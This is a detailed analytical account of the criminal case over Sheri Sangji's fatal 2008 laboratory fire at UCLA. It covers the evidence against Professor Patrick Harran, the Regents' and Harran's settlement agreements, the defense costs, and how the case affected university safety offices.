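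Baudendistel called Harran's claims "at best misleading". Harran may have misremembered, since he had said "I think". But Roberts testified that Harran reviewed the group's notebooks on his visits, so he could have checked how often Sangji had run the reaction.

Harran tested Sangji himself on her first day, watching on and off for four or five hours as she ran a small reaction that included transferring a chemical that does not ignite in air. He argued that the technique for tert-butyllithium was essentially the same. Baudendistel found this unbelievable, and wrote that habits that were acceptable with a harmless liquid had directly caused the fire.

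Harran relied on Hurley to teach Sangji how to handle tert-butyllithium itself. "I assumed that Paul would show her how to do that," he testified. He had never asked Hurley what he had taught her, and he had not discussed the chemical's properties with her himself. Hurley thought he had probably helped Sangji, but he could not remember doing so or ever discussing the hazards with her.

Other witnesses suggest Sangji did get some instruction. Roberts said Hurley had taught her about the reaction, and Ding remembered seeing the two of them set up a reaction with tert-butyllithium at her fume hood some time before November. Ding noticed a cannula needle there and assumed they would use it for the transfer. If he was right, Sangji may never have practiced the syringe method with this chemical under supervision. Baudendistel inferred instead that Hurley had given her some guidance on the syringe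 method, because she and Hurley used many of the same poor techniques.

Baudendistel therefore probably went too far in concluding that Sangji was not properly trained, "if at all". But the state standard required more than a demonstration. Training had to cover the chemicals' hazards and how employees could protect themselves, including emergency procedures and protective equipment. Nobody remembered teaching her this about tert-butyllithium, and UCLA had no record of it.

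Harran's reliance on Hurley sounds more like carelessness than willingness to leave Sangji untrained. His best argument that he had not acted willfully was that he honestly believed a capable colleague had trained her. But he gave a more damaging answer when explaining why she had not attended the university's general safety session, saying that "the training that she would receive would be provided by me". Prosecutors could argue from this that he knew he was responsible for training her and knew he had not told her about the chemical's dangers.

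### The missing written procedure

UCLA's manual required written procedures that covered protective equipment and emergencies. After the fire, Harran told Cal/OSHA and the safety office that his group used Sigma-Aldrich's bulletin AL-134 as its standard operating procedure. He e-mailed the bulletin to Wheatley, who had asked for evidence that the group had such a procedure.

Under oath in December 2009, Harran described the bulletin as general guidance. He said chemists passed this knowledge from one generation to the next, and called it "lore". He confirmed that the laboratory did not keep a copy of the bulletin and that he had never discussed it with Sangji. Hurley thought he might never have read it. Ding said he generally followed it, except that he did not pressurize the bottle.

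Harran gave a demonstration the day after the fire that raised further doubts. Joel Aplin, a UCLA deputy fire marshal, watched him draw a small amount of liquid through a needle about one and a half or two inches long, with no second needle in the bottle to supply nitrogen. Wheatley remembered Harran saying that Sangji's method was appropriate, but Aplin did not believe the question came up that day. Harran may only have been showing what he thought Sangji had done. But if Wheatley remembered correctly, Harran first defended a method he later criticized.

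The missing procedure supported the prosecution's case on training, although it was not one of the three violations in the original complaint. Without a written method in use, Sangji depended on whatever Hurley told her.

### What Harran knew about lab coats

The evidence of willfulness was stronger on lab coats, because Harran could see whether people were wearing them. Roberts testified that Harran saw people without coats and said nothing. Chen said Sangji usually did not wear one, and Ding had seen her working at the fume hood without one. Hurley could not recall Harran ever telling people to wear them. Roberts, Ding and Chen still worked in Harran's group when they testified, so they had little to gain by giving evidence against him.

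Some of their testimony helped Harran. Roberts and Ding both said he had told them to get a coat from the stockroom when they joined. Harran said he had never seen Sangji at the hood without a coat. He admitted seeing Hurley and Roberts without coats, but said they had not been doing anything dangerous. On the morning of the fire he talked to Sangji mostly in the student office, so he may not have seen what she was wearing at the hood. Prosecutors would have to rely on the group's usual practice to show that he knew she was likely to work without a coat.

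It is less clear whether she had a coat at all. Purchase records showed three coats bought on Harran's account, all before she started work, and Baudendistel concluded that there was no evidence anyone had issued her one. But the records do not reliably show who had a coat. One order was in Roberts's name, although he testified that he had used a coat he already owned. Ding said that Sangji had one and wore it occasionally, and Harran said that there were spares in the laboratory. She probably could have worn one, but that would not have fully answered the charge that Harran had failed to require suitable clothing.

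### Why the inspection report mattered

Witnesses could disagree about what Harran saw on his rounds, but he confirmed under oath that he had received Wheatley's report, which was sent to him seven weeks before the fire. He therefore could not credibly claim that nobody had told him about the missing coats. He argued instead that the finding was doubtful and that coats were optional.

The report also helped prove the charge about correcting hazards. That standard required correction "in a timely manner based on the severity of the hazard", and the report showed that Harran and UCLA knew about the missing coats by a specific date. Cal/OSHA had already used the inspection this way in its civil citation. Because Wheatley sent copies to Peck and the department chair, the report was also evidence against the university.

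Wheatley's report was not a legal order. Cal/OSHA could fine an employer up to $15,000 a day for missing a citation's correction deadline, but Wheatley worked for UCLA and had no such power. His report, which was addressed to Harran, mattered to prosecutors only as evidence that Harran had been warned about the lab coats. Wheatley had also noticed that the group had no written safety policies. He would normally have included this in the report, but because the laboratory was new, he told the group in person instead. Prosecutors therefore had only his memory of the conversation to show that he had raised the problem.

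Wheatley, the university's own inspector, had agreed by e-mail to wait, which also helped Harran. A jury might well have hesitated to find that Harran had willfully delayed a correction when the inspector had accepted the delay.

### Linking the violations to the death

The coroner attributed Sangji's death to her burns, but prosecutors also had to connect the burns to a violation. Harran had told Porras that he believed using a cannula would have avoided the accident, which gave them some help on training. It was harder to prove that a lab coat would have saved her. Baudendistel wrote that she would have lived if Harran had used a written procedure, trained her properly and made sure that she wore suitable clothing. This is plausible for the three measures together, but each count concerned a separate violation.

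### The charging decision

Baudendistel finished his report in December 2009, but the district attorney, Steve Cooley, did not file charges until 27 December 2011. The three-year legal deadline was then two days away, according to the Daily Bruin (2012). Harran and the Regents each faced three counts under section 6425, and Harran's total later rose to four.

On the original counts, Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison, and the Regents faced a fine of up to $4.5 million, about 140 times the civil penalty. Harran's maximum was less than three full three-year terms because California law shortens the later terms when a judge imposes consecutive sentences.

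Baudendistel had recommended a manslaughter charge, but Cooley did not bring one, and press reports of the charges do not explain why. Section 6425 explicitly allowed a manslaughter prosecution as well. He also still had time to bring one, since the limit for involuntary manslaughter is three years too, according to Los Angeles County's account of an unrelated police shooting.

Other California prosecutors have charged manslaughter after deaths at work. In 2009, the San Joaquin County district attorney charged a farm labor company with manslaughter and Labor Code violations over the death of Maria Isabel Vasquez Jimenez, a 17-year-old worker, according to ISHN's *California employer charged with manslaughter in 2008 death of 17-year-old farm worker* (2009). In Santa Clara County, a grand jury indicted a construction company, its owner and a manager for manslaughter after a wall of earth collapsed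 at a site in 2012. Someone had disregarded a notice to stop work there, according to Landscape Architect's *California County D.A., "Workplace Safety Is Not an Option"* (2014). Wheatley had never told Harran's group to stop work, but there is no evidence that this was why Cooley did not charge manslaughter.

Cooley also issued a warrant for Harran's arrest, which was withdrawn on 3 January 2012, as Monforton (2012) reported. Later that month the Los Angeles Times obtained Baudendistel's report, which had not been public. Reed said he "vehemently" disagreed with its findings, and Harran's lawyer, Thomas O'Brien, said it contained numerous misstatements. The court scheduled Harran's arraignment for 2 February.

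## What was argued in court, and how did the settlements end the case?

Harran did not enter a plea on 2 February 2012, and by 27 July the court had postponed his arraignment five times. That day, the Regents signed an agreement with the district attorney that removed them from the case. Harran, who had faced the same three counts, fought the charges for almost two more years before reaching his own agreement.

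### The Regents' agreement

The Regents did not plead guilty under the July deal, though newspapers often called it a plea bargain. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* required prosecutors to ask the court to dismiss all three counts with prejudice, which would prevent them from bringing the charges again. In return, the Regents accepted responsibility for "the conditions under which the laboratory was operated" on the day of the fire. They also agreed not to dispute Cal/OSHA's findings that they had not adequately trained Sangji, required suitable protective equipment or established a standard operating procedure for transferring pyrophoric chemicals. They made both concessions "for purposes of this agreement only", which limited their use against the university in other cases.

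In the agreement, the district attorney's office said it had settled with the Regents partly because they had cooperated and had already improved safety at UCLA. It also said that the university could have lost research funding and licenses if convicted, which would have harmed students and employees on campuses unconnected to the fire. Convicting a single professor would not have had such wide effects, but the office declined to explain why it had left Harran out. Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, said that the cases against the Regents and Harran were "different types of cases" and called the charges against Harran "an injustice", according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents strike deal in lab death case*.

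The Regents had to endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name for students of environmental law at Berkeley, and UCLA had to pay up to $50,000 for extra Cal/OSHA inspections. The safety terms ran for four years. They applied to every chemistry and biochemistry department in the system, as UC San Diego's *UC Regents Laboratory Safety Settlement for the Department of Chemistry-Biochemistry* explains to that campus's researchers, but not to other departments or to the university's hospitals. The main ones were:

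- **Training:** New principal investigators could not run a laboratory or supervise anyone in it until they had completed safety training. Existing principal investigators and laboratory staff had to complete it too.
- **Written procedures:** For a long list of hazardous chemicals, including tert-butyllithium, the laboratory's most experienced people had to write a standard operating procedure. The principal investigator and everyone doing the work had to sign it. They had to revise it if they scaled up a reaction beyond what it covered.
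- **Protective equipment:** At UCLA, anyone working with pyrophoric materials or flammable liquids had to wear a flame-resistant lab coat. The principal investigator or the safety office had to remove people who lacked the required equipment, and keep a record of each removal.
- **Working alone:** Nobody at UCLA could handle pyrophoric liquids alone.
- **Stopping work:** UCLA's safety office had to order an immediate halt to any activity that could imminently cause serious injury.
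- **Outside inspections:** Cal/OSHA could inspect up to three times a year without advance notice.

Several of these terms correspond closely to what went wrong in Harran's laboratory. Sangji was working without a lab coat and had tripled the scale of a reaction for which her group had no written procedure in use. UCLA had not required Harran, her principal investigator, to take safety training. In *UC*, a message to other safety professionals two days after the signing, Langerman (2012) singled out the rules on training and written procedures as precedents that would set "a new, high bar". Langerman later testified for the prosecution.

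The Regents risked little by breaking the agreement. Twice a year, each campus's safety director had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the campus was in substantial compliance. But only a knowing and material violation counted as a breach. An employee's violation counted against the Regents only if the campus's vice chancellor for research learned of it and did not start to correct it within 30 days. Prosecutors then had to give the Regents a chance to respond before taking the matter to a retired judge, who could impose a penalty of up to $500,000. That was a ninth of the maximum fine the Regents had faced on the original charges, which prosecutors could not revive.

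The agreement also barred the university's leaders and lawyers from publicly denying responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory. On the day of the deal, Reed said that Sangji's death was "a tragedy but not a crime", a line that UCLA repeated for years. He probably did not break the agreement, because the Regents had accepted responsibility for the conditions without admitting an offense. The university could still argue publicly that prosecutors should never have charged anyone.

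### The preliminary hearing

Harran's preliminary hearing opened on Friday 16 November 2012, according to the Daily Bruin's *Professor faces preliminary hearing for lab fire death* (2012). Judge Lisa Lench heard the case on six days spread over a month. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a trial. The defense has little reason to reveal its whole case at that stage, so Harran's lead lawyer, Thomas O'Brien, made many of his points by cross-examining prosecution witnesses.

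Some of O'Brien's early questions concerned the cause of death. According to Chemjobber (2012), a chemistry blogger who followed the case through *Chemical & Engineering News* reports, O'Brien asked why Sangji's heart had stopped during her third operation, how much of the burning came from the chemical and how much from her clothes, and whether a doctor had examined her brain. Chemjobber thought O'Brien was trying to separate her death from her injuries. This would have mattered because the felony required a violation that caused death or lasting harm, but her burns were severe enough to make the argument unpromising.

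Langerman testified on 20 November that Sangji should not have handled tert-butyllithium without specific training and without studying the manufacturer's instructions. He said she "absolutely did not have sufficient skill, knowledge or training". He also testified that the laboratory had inadequate equipment and did not provide its staff with protective clothing, and that the accident was predictable and preventable. Chemjobber (2012) quotes much of this from the Associated Press in *Day 3 of preliminary hearings*.

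Langerman said that Sangji had made errors in procedure, and that the plunger had probably failed after she had successfully transferred the first portion. He also said that she had titrated the tert-butyllithium to test its concentration before the fatal reaction. This meant she had some experience with the chemical beyond the October run, which helped the defense a little, although doing the titrations without an accident is poor evidence of good technique.

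O'Brien objected that the prosecution had not established Langerman as an expert in reconstructing laboratory accidents. Before the testimony continued, Lench let O'Brien question Langerman about his past investigations, including how many had been at universities. Langerman was an experienced consultant, but he had publicly criticized UCLA since 2009. Reed told reporters outside the court that Langerman's testimony had done nothing to turn a tragedy into a crime.

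### "An experienced chemist"

The defense argued that Sangji knew enough chemistry to decide for herself what to wear, and that she had chosen not to wear a lab coat. Harran's lawyers said he believed that her previous employer and a senior member of his group had trained her adequately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA chemistry professor ordered to stand trial in fatal lab fire*.

When O'Brien cross-examined Langerman on 18 December, he cited a small test reaction that Harran had watched Sangji perform in October. She had clamped the bottle that time, and Harran had called her technique "perfect". She had handled a solution of Grubbs II, a ruthenium catalyst, inside a sealed plastic bag with built-in gloves. Chemjobber (2012), in *#SheriSangji preliminary hearing*, objected that this catalyst is barely sensitive to air. Handling it badly may cause a slight color change and a poor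 yield, whereas bad technique with tert-butyllithium starts a fire. Harran could therefore have watched her make a serious mistake without either of them noticing. This is a strong objection to using the test as evidence of competence, but it does not show that Harran's praise was insincere.

O'Brien then tried to shift responsibility to Paul Hurley. Sangji had used some of the same poor techniques as Hurley, so O'Brien suggested that she had been "trained, albeit improperly" by Hurley. Langerman would not agree. Hurley could not remember training her, and Hui Ding, who had seen the two of them together, had not been sure what they were doing.

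Even if O'Brien was right, he came close to conceding that nobody had trained Sangji properly, which was part of the charge. His argument helped Harran mainly on willfulness, where Langerman gave Harran some support. Langerman agreed that Harran could reasonably rely on Hurley, who had a doctorate and had published work involving pyrophoric chemicals, to devise a proper method for the transfer, but said Harran still had to make sure the training was appropriate.

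The argument about the coat was weaker, because the charge was that Harran had not required suitable clothing. The Scientific American blog post *Facing felony charges in lab death of Sheri Sangji, UCLA settles* pointed out that a professor can bar people from the laboratory if they refuse safety equipment, and Harran had the authority to do this.

O'Brien did better when he asked what difference a coat would have made. Langerman answered that it would "more likely than not" have slowed the ignition and would have reduced Sangji's injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial decision delayed in UCLA lab death case*. A jury would have needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard, that the violation caused her death. Prosecutors had a stronger argument about training, writing that Sangji would still be alive if someone had properly trained her.

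### "They need to know what the law is"

Harran's lawyers also argued that UCLA had never spelled out his obligations under the state labor code. He had been at the university for less than six months, and his laboratory was run much like others. LAist's *Judge rules UCLA chemistry professor will stand trial in lab death* quoted O'Brien as saying that, to hold someone criminally responsible, "they need to know what the law is."

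There was plenty of evidence that UCLA had told Harran very little, including the missing safety training and manual. Chemjobber (2012), in *Day 5 of the #SheriSangji preliminary hearing*, found this defense much less objectionable than the claim that Sangji was experienced. One reader of the blog thought the two contradicted each other, since they portrayed a recent graduate as highly experienced and her professor as insufficiently trained. They are not strictly inconsistent, because Sangji's claimed experience was in chemistry, while Harran's lack of training concerned his legal duties. But a jury might have found it odd to expect Sangji to protect herself without instructions while excusing Harran because he had not received any.

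The argument faced a bigger obstacle in law, because the definition of willfulness did not require Harran to know the regulations. It could still have helped him with a jury or at sentencing. Prosecutors accused him of a "roll the dice" attitude to safety, according to *UCLA professor to stand trial in death of assistant in lab fire* (Christensen, 2013). Craig Hum, the deputy district attorney, argued that a prosecution would deter practices that "go on in a lot of different laboratories". The fact that these practices were common may make Harran look less reckless, but it also gave prosecutors a reason to make an example of him.

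This defense in effect blamed the university, which was paying for it. But the Regents had already settled, and prosecutors could not revive the charges against them, so Harran's lawyers could criticize UCLA's training without putting the Regents at risk of conviction.

### The attack on the investigator

In July 2012, the week the Regents settled, Harran's lawyers challenged the credibility of Brian Baudendistel, whose report was the basis for the charges. They said in court papers that his fingerprints matched those of a teenager who had pleaded no contest to a murder in Northern California in 1985. Baudendistel told the Los Angeles Times that it was a case of mistaken identity. The lawyers argued that the court could not trust his report because he was lying about his past.

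Cal/OSHA replied that the allegation had nothing to do with how Sangji died or with the evidence its investigation had collected. The *Scientific American* post also objected that if one false statement discredits everything a person says, the same rule could be applied to Harran, who had called a 23-year-old with a bachelor's degree an experienced chemist. That comparison goes too far, because Harran was giving an opinion about Sangji's skill and may have believed it. But the tactic was still risky for a defendant whose own statements had changed over time.

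The attack also didn't affect most of the evidence, whoever was right about the fingerprints. Harran, Peck, Gibson and Roberts had testified under oath, and Wheatley's inspection report and e-mails did not depend on Baudendistel. A court had more reason to be cautious about his conclusions and the excerpts he chose. Lench rejected the request to disqualify him, and he testified at the hearing.

### The order to stand trial

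At the end of the hearing, Lench allowed the defense to file written motions asking her to dismiss the charges or reduce them to misdemeanors. Besides the arguments from the hearing, Harran's lawyers wrote that his reputation had already been damaged and that he faced a possible loss of research funding and difficulty recruiting students and staff. They also said that his research on cancer and obesity showed his devotion to "promoting and protecting society". UCLA's chancellor, Gene Block, offered the university's "unwavering" support.

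On 26 April 2013, Lench refused to dismiss the case and ordered Harran to stand trial. She said it was "not a run of the mill crime", but she found enough evidence to go ahead. Reports from that day confirm this date, although two later accounts give different ones. Benderly gives November 2012, when the hearing began, and Allen gives August 2013, when a second judge refused to dismiss the case. The Daily Bruin's *Judge orders UCLA professor to stand trial in lab death case* (2013) also described the August ruling as an order to stand trial, which may have started the confusion.

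Prosecutors had filed three counts in 2011. After the preliminary hearing they added a fourth, about body protection for employees whose work exposes them to hazardous materials. According to Hoff (2013), in *Judge enters not guilty plea for Patrick Harran*, the district attorney's spokeswoman called it a technicality that did not affect the maximum sentence of four and a half years. On 9 May 2013 a judge entered not-guilty pleas to all four counts, over the objection of Harran's lawyers, who wanted to challenge the charges first.

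### Who was Sangji's employer?

The challenge came before Judge George Lomeli, who had taken over the case for trial. Harran's lawyers filed three motions, according to a *Chemical & Engineering News* report shared on an e-mail list for safety professionals. They asked for a Franks hearing, in which a defendant challenges the truthfulness of a sworn statement used to obtain a warrant. They also filed a demurrer, arguing that the charges were legally defective even if the alleged facts were true, and asked Lomeli to dismiss the case for lack of probable cause.

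The legal dispute centered on who Sangji's employer was. Harran's lawyers argued that the charges applied only to employers and that her contract was with the university. Section 6425 did cover supervising employees, but Harran could be guilty under it only if he had violated a safety standard. The standard on correcting hazards was addressed to "every employer", so the defense could argue that it imposed no duty on a supervisor, however much control he had over the laboratory.

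Prosecutors had a good answer in section 6425, which expressly included employees who control a workplace or another employee. That provision would have very little effect if standards addressed to employers could never apply to such employees. The better reading is probably that a supervisor can be liable when he controls the work and willfully lets the employer's duty go unmet. But the defense argument was not frivolous, because criminal courts usually resolve serious doubts about a statute in the defendant's favor.

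A reader of Chemjobber's blog argued on practical grounds that only the employer should be liable, since it pays for training and insurance and can fire a supervisor who ignores its instructions. That might work in a company that disciplines its managers. But UCLA's safety office had done nothing to professors who let their staff work unprotected, so holding only the university liable would have left Harran's conduct to a disciplinary system that hardly existed.

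Lomeli denied all three motions on 26 August 2013. "The court concludes that he's an employer. Period," he said, citing Harran's authority to recruit, interview and hire staff. He added that even if this were wrong, Harran was a "supervisorial employee" whom prosecutors could charge under the law. *Well, that was quick* (Chemjobber, 2013) quotes both findings from the local news site Patch.

The first finding is more questionable. Another reader of the blog objected that professors at public universities only recommend candidates, and that the administration does the hiring. The district attorney's own agreement with the Regents also stated that "the Regents are the employer" and described Harran as Sangji's direct supervisor. The Regents had accepted those facts only for that agreement, so they did not bind Lomeli, but prosecutors could not easily claim the description was wrong. Lomeli's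 second finding fits both the agreement and the statute's wording, and it was enough to let the case continue.

Lomeli also held that prosecutors had shown a "strong suspicion" that Harran had committed the crimes, noting that they did not yet have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. His decision meant that a jury could hear the case, but gave little indication of whether it would convict.

On 24 October 2013, Harran's lawyers asked the California Court of Appeal to intervene. Their petition repeated much of the demurrer, including the argument that the university was the employer and Harran merely a supervisor. According to *#SheriSangji update* (Chemjobber, 2014), the case could not proceed until the court acted on the petition, and it had not done so by mid-January 2014. Harran settled that June without an appellate decision on who the employer was.

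### Harran's agreement

The charges had been pending for two and a half years when Harran and the district attorney entered their deferred prosecution agreement on 20 June 2014. Harran had refused any plea bargain that carried a conviction, and this deal did not require him to plead guilty or no contest. The charges would stay in place for up to five years. In that time he had to:

- complete 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospital system, in jobs such as delivering food to patients;
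- develop a seven-week organic chemistry course and teach it every summer for five years, for South Central Scholars, a volunteer organization that helps inner-city students prepare for college;
- speak to incoming UCLA chemistry and biology students about laboratory safety;
- pay $10,000 to the Grossman Burn Center, where Sangji was treated;
- avoid further violations of the state labor code.

These terms come from Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* and from Monforton (2014), who quotes the list in *Chemical & Engineering News*. UCLA described the last condition more narrowly, as no further "material" health or safety violations in his laboratory.

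Harran accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, in much the same words as the Regents had, but did not concede any willful violation. He and UCLA agreed not to deny that responsibility. Some reports emphasized that he had accepted responsibility and others that he had admitted no wrongdoing, and both were accurate.

He conceded more about his own position, acknowledging that he was "the supervisor having direction, management and control" of Sangji, according to NBC Los Angeles. This wording closely follows section 6425 and matches Lomeli's second finding. The quoted passage does not call him her employer, so he gave up little of the argument he had taken to the appeal court. He also told the judge he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel" in his laboratory.

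Harran's agreement put more pressure on him than the Regents' agreement put on them. The charges against the Regents were dropped at once, and a breach could cost them only money. If Harran broke his terms, the four felony charges could go to trial. He had to return to court regularly for the judge to check his progress, and the judge warned that he would have "one chance to get this right". But the required teaching, hospital work and payment did not change how he ran his laboratory, and only the ban on further violations directly affected his research group.

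Sangji's brother and sister opposed the deal in court, and the family called it "barely a slap on the wrist". Her sister, Naveen, was disappointed there would be no trial. Harran had told the court that what happened to Sangji was "absolutely horrible" and had offered the family his condolences. Naveen noted that the settlement had required him to make a statement, according to the Associated Press' *Settlement in case of UCLA chemist in fatal fire*. O'Brien said Harran felt great remorse and would for the rest of his life.

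Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University, was "dismayed" that Harran could remain in charge of a research group. He told *Chemistry World* that $10,000 was trivial for someone earning $300,000 a year, and suggested that house arrest would have sent a stronger message. Hum called the agreement the "best resolution possible". He had obvious reasons for caution, because the appeal court might have narrowed the law and a jury would have heard that UCLA's own inspector had agreed to wait.

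Harran's research also continued. His lawyers had warned in 2013 that he could lose funding, but Monforton noted that Harran's laboratory announced two federal grants on its website in April and June 2014, just before and around the time of the settlement. He may still have lost other grants or recruits because of the prosecution, but such losses can't be counted.

### The early dismissal

The agreement was due to run until June 2019. At a routine status hearing on 6 September 2018, O'Brien asked Lomeli to shorten it, saying that Harran had completed everything it required. Prosecutors objected, but Lomeli dismissed the case nine months early.

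Harran could have finished his service hours, his payment and five summers of teaching by then, but the five years he had to complete without a violation had not passed. Lomeli in effect excused him from the rest. This made little practical difference if Harran was going to comply anyway, but it removed the threat of a trial sooner than prosecutors had agreed to.

The early dismissal also deprived Sangji's family of the final hearing in 2019, where they had planned to attend and speak. Naveen Sangji described this as their right. She learned of the decision five days after it was made, and told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had informed the family that an early dismissal was possible.

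### Who paid for the defense

The university paid nearly $4.5 million for both defendants' lawyers, covering more than 7,700 hours of work before any trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA's legal fees in fatal lab fire case neared $4.5 million* (2014). The newspaper obtained the records through a public records request. Nearly 60 lawyers, paralegals and others billed for the case.

| Law firm | Client or role | Approximate fees |
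|---|---|---|
| Paul Hastings | Harran | $3.1 million |
| Manatt, Phelps and Phillips | The Regents | $1.3 million |
| Munger, Tolles and Olson | A smaller role in the defense | $85,000 |

O'Brien charged up to $750 an hour and billed about $526,000. One of his junior colleagues billed about $792,000. The total was close to the largest fine the Regents could have received.

UCLA said that defending itself and its professor was its "right and obligation". The money for the defense came from a self-insurance fund covering the whole university system. *UC spends almost $4.5M in laboratory fire case* (Hoff, 2014) reports a spokesman's statement that the fund existed for such costs. UCLA also said it had spent more than $20 million on laboratory safety since the fire, and called the charges "an unfortunate distraction" from that work. Naveen Sangji replied that the legal fees would have bought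 86,000 lab coats. She said her sister might still be alive if UCLA had spent even a small part of the money on training and fire-resistant clothing before the fire.

Harran was entitled to a defense, and an employer that refuses to pay for one may leave an innocent employee to face ruin, so it would be unfair to treat the whole sum as money UCLA could have spent on safety. But because UCLA paid the fees, Harran's liability was only partly personal. He alone faced prison and a criminal record, while the university bore almost all of the financial cost. He paid $10,000 himself, about a third of one percent of what his lawyers received.

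### What the courts left undecided

The case ended without an appeals court ruling on whether a principal investigator can violate a safety standard addressed to employers. Judge Lomeli thought that Harran was an employer or, if not, a supervisor whom the law covered. Another California judge could find his reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. *Chemistry World* said the case could have set a precedent for holding university researchers liable.

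No jury decided what willfulness means for a professor who leaves training to a senior colleague, or who sees people without lab coats and says nothing. Judges Lench and Lomeli found enough evidence to let a jury consider those questions, which is some warning to other professors. But they did not find that Harran had acted willfully, and neither agreement required anyone to admit willfulness. It is also unknown whether prosecutors could have proved beyond reasonable doubt that a lab coat or better training would have saved Sangji's life.

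At least one supervisor had been charged over a workplace death before Harran. Russ Phifer, a safety consultant, recalled on the safety professionals' e-mail list that the authorities had charged a plant supervisor after a worker died from exposure to arsine gas in 1987. That supervisor was eventually exonerated. Phifer thought Harran's case was new only because the defendant was a professor and the accident had happened in a chemical laboratory.

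## How did the case change what safety offices could demand of professors?

The prosecution gave safety offices no new legal powers, since it ended without a conviction and the standards at issue had applied to university laboratories for years. It could still change their leverage over reluctant professors. UCLA's office gained considerable leverage after the fire, but mostly before prosecutors charged anyone. The clearest addition from the criminal case was four years of outside checks on chemistry departments, which came from the Regents' agreement rather than the charges against Harran.

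### How a prosecution can strengthen a safety office

Prosecutors had used Wheatley's report as evidence of what Harran knew, so after December 2011 any professor who received such a report could see that it might be used in court. Inspectors needed no extra authority to send a professor a dated, written finding, and a professor who had received one could no longer claim ignorance of the problem.

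The university's central safety managers emphasized this point at a compliance conference in January 2013. Their presentation, *Laboratory Safety at UC* (Young and Smith, 2013), listed "correcting all findings" from inspections among a principal investigator's duties. One slide, headed "Be a Manager, Go to Jail", was about a different law, a 1990 California act that makes managers criminally liable for failing to disclose serious concealed dangers. The threat of jail was therefore two decades old, but safety managers could now point to Harran as a professor who was facing it.

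The threat of prosecution gives safety offices little leverage over everyday violations. Section 6425 applies only when someone dies or suffers a lasting injury, so a professor who ignores a report about lab coats will almost certainly not be prosecuted. The threat works best on professors who take unlikely disasters seriously, and many of them probably comply already.

The charges against the Regents gave senior administrators their own reason to back inspectors. To explain why all ten campuses had to follow terms that arose from a fire at one, Young and Smith cited the funding and licenses the university could have lost. The advisory group for the negotiations included Gibson, other safety managers and several chemistry professors, so safety staff had a say in the demands they would later have to enforce. The university's provost wrote to the whole system a week after the signing. Department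 chairs now had to help ensure that researchers met the terms.

The agreement also let people outside the university check what professors were doing. The university had to give prosecutors and the Bureau of Investigations a list of its chemistry and biochemistry laboratories, with the principal investigator for each. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office could still prosecute the Regents for false statements or perjury in carrying out the agreement. A campus safety director who could not honestly sign the twice-yearly certificate had a strong argument to make to a chair or a vice chancellor.

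At least one campus passed this pressure on to individual professors. UC Riverside told every chemistry and biochemistry professor who ran a laboratory to complete a form by 10 January 2013. The campus had to comply by 11 January and certify this in writing to the university's lawyers, who would forward the certification to the district attorney. With that deadline, an inspector could not easily have agreed by e-mail to wait, as Wheatley had in 2008.

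Finally, professors who feared liability might ask for help they had once declined. Craig Merlic, a UCLA chemist who chaired his department's safety committee, collected his colleagues' reactions for a talk. In one e-mail included in Merlic's *Academic Laboratory Safety in a Post 12/29 World* (2013), a professor who taught a laboratory class asked "if I am being held responsible for any accidents" and requested detailed instructions. UC Santa Barbara's chemistry department posted a memo on the liability of principal investigators, titled *UCLA Settlement and Researcher Responsibility*.

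Others were less receptive. One unnamed professor told Merlic that safety was "not our responsibility" and that the safety office should do all the training. A colleague, Professor Yaghi, called this completely wrong, but added that the office lacked the technical knowledge. Merlic chose some of these quotations for comic effect, so they are poor evidence of how common each view was.

### What worked against it

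UCLA undercut its inspectors' warnings by standing behind Harran. It paid for his lawyers, and he kept his job and his laboratory. Other professors could reasonably conclude that the university would side with them too. They could still face prison, but there was little sign that ignoring an inspector would damage their careers. Enforcement could be much stricter in industry. Benderly quotes William Banholzer, a former technology chief at Dow Chemical, who said that the company dismissed people who violated its safety rules and that he would "go into a lab and shut them down."

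A safety office also takes a risk when it records a hazard and doesn't get it fixed, since Wheatley's report counted against the university as well as Harran. An office can reduce that risk by following up faster or by recording less.

UCLA's safety office chose to record more of the safety problems it saw. Gibson told faculty that his staff did not intend to be the police, but had "an obligation to record observations of serious safety issues" even outside scheduled inspections. Merlic also cited a complaint by Ken Bradley, the professor who chaired the campus safety committee, who thought the policy made the office look like "a policing entity out to punish and not to be trusted". Several campus units proposed appointing safety coordinators who would inspect laboratories and give advice but would not have to write up violations. Researchers might well have been more open with these coordinators,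 but a professor who got only advice would have had no written notice, and the office would have had no record to show a dean.

Scientists were wary of written records before the Harran case. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey, who study how organizations respond to law, did fieldwork from 2001 to 2007 at a private research university they call Eastern. Federal environmental inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations there, and the university had agreed to build a system for managing laboratory hazards, including consequences for people who broke the rules. Their 2013 paper, *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describes the long committee meetings that followed. Laboratory staff did not want minor violations on record, and under the final rules such violations led to a discussion, then perhaps an oral warning, with nothing in writing. One committee member objected that somebody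 could get five oral warnings from five different people and never have to fix the problem.

A prosecution that relies on an inspection report gives people another reason to discuss safety problems without writing them down. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happened after 2011.

### Which changes came before the charges?

Cal/OSHA announced its criminal investigation on 29 June 2009, and prosecutors filed charges on 27 December 2011. Anything UCLA did before the announcement must have had causes other than professors' fear of personal liability, such as the death itself, the publicity and the civil citations. Between the announcement and the charges, the threat of prosecution could have played some part, but the university faced that threat along with Harran.

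UCLA made several safety changes by the end of June 2009, well before Harran faced charges. Soon after Sangji died, the safety office began reviewing its programs and sped up its inspections of every laboratory, according to the chancellor's message in UCLA's *Laboratory Safety on Campus*. Schonhaut reported that by 5 May, the day after Cal/OSHA issued its citations, the university had bought flame-resistant coats and updated its procedures for dangerous chemicals. By June, UCLA and Harran had also corrected the four cited violations and nearly a dozen others from Wheatley's October inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*, so the corrections that Wheatley had allowed to wait for Harran's move were complete.

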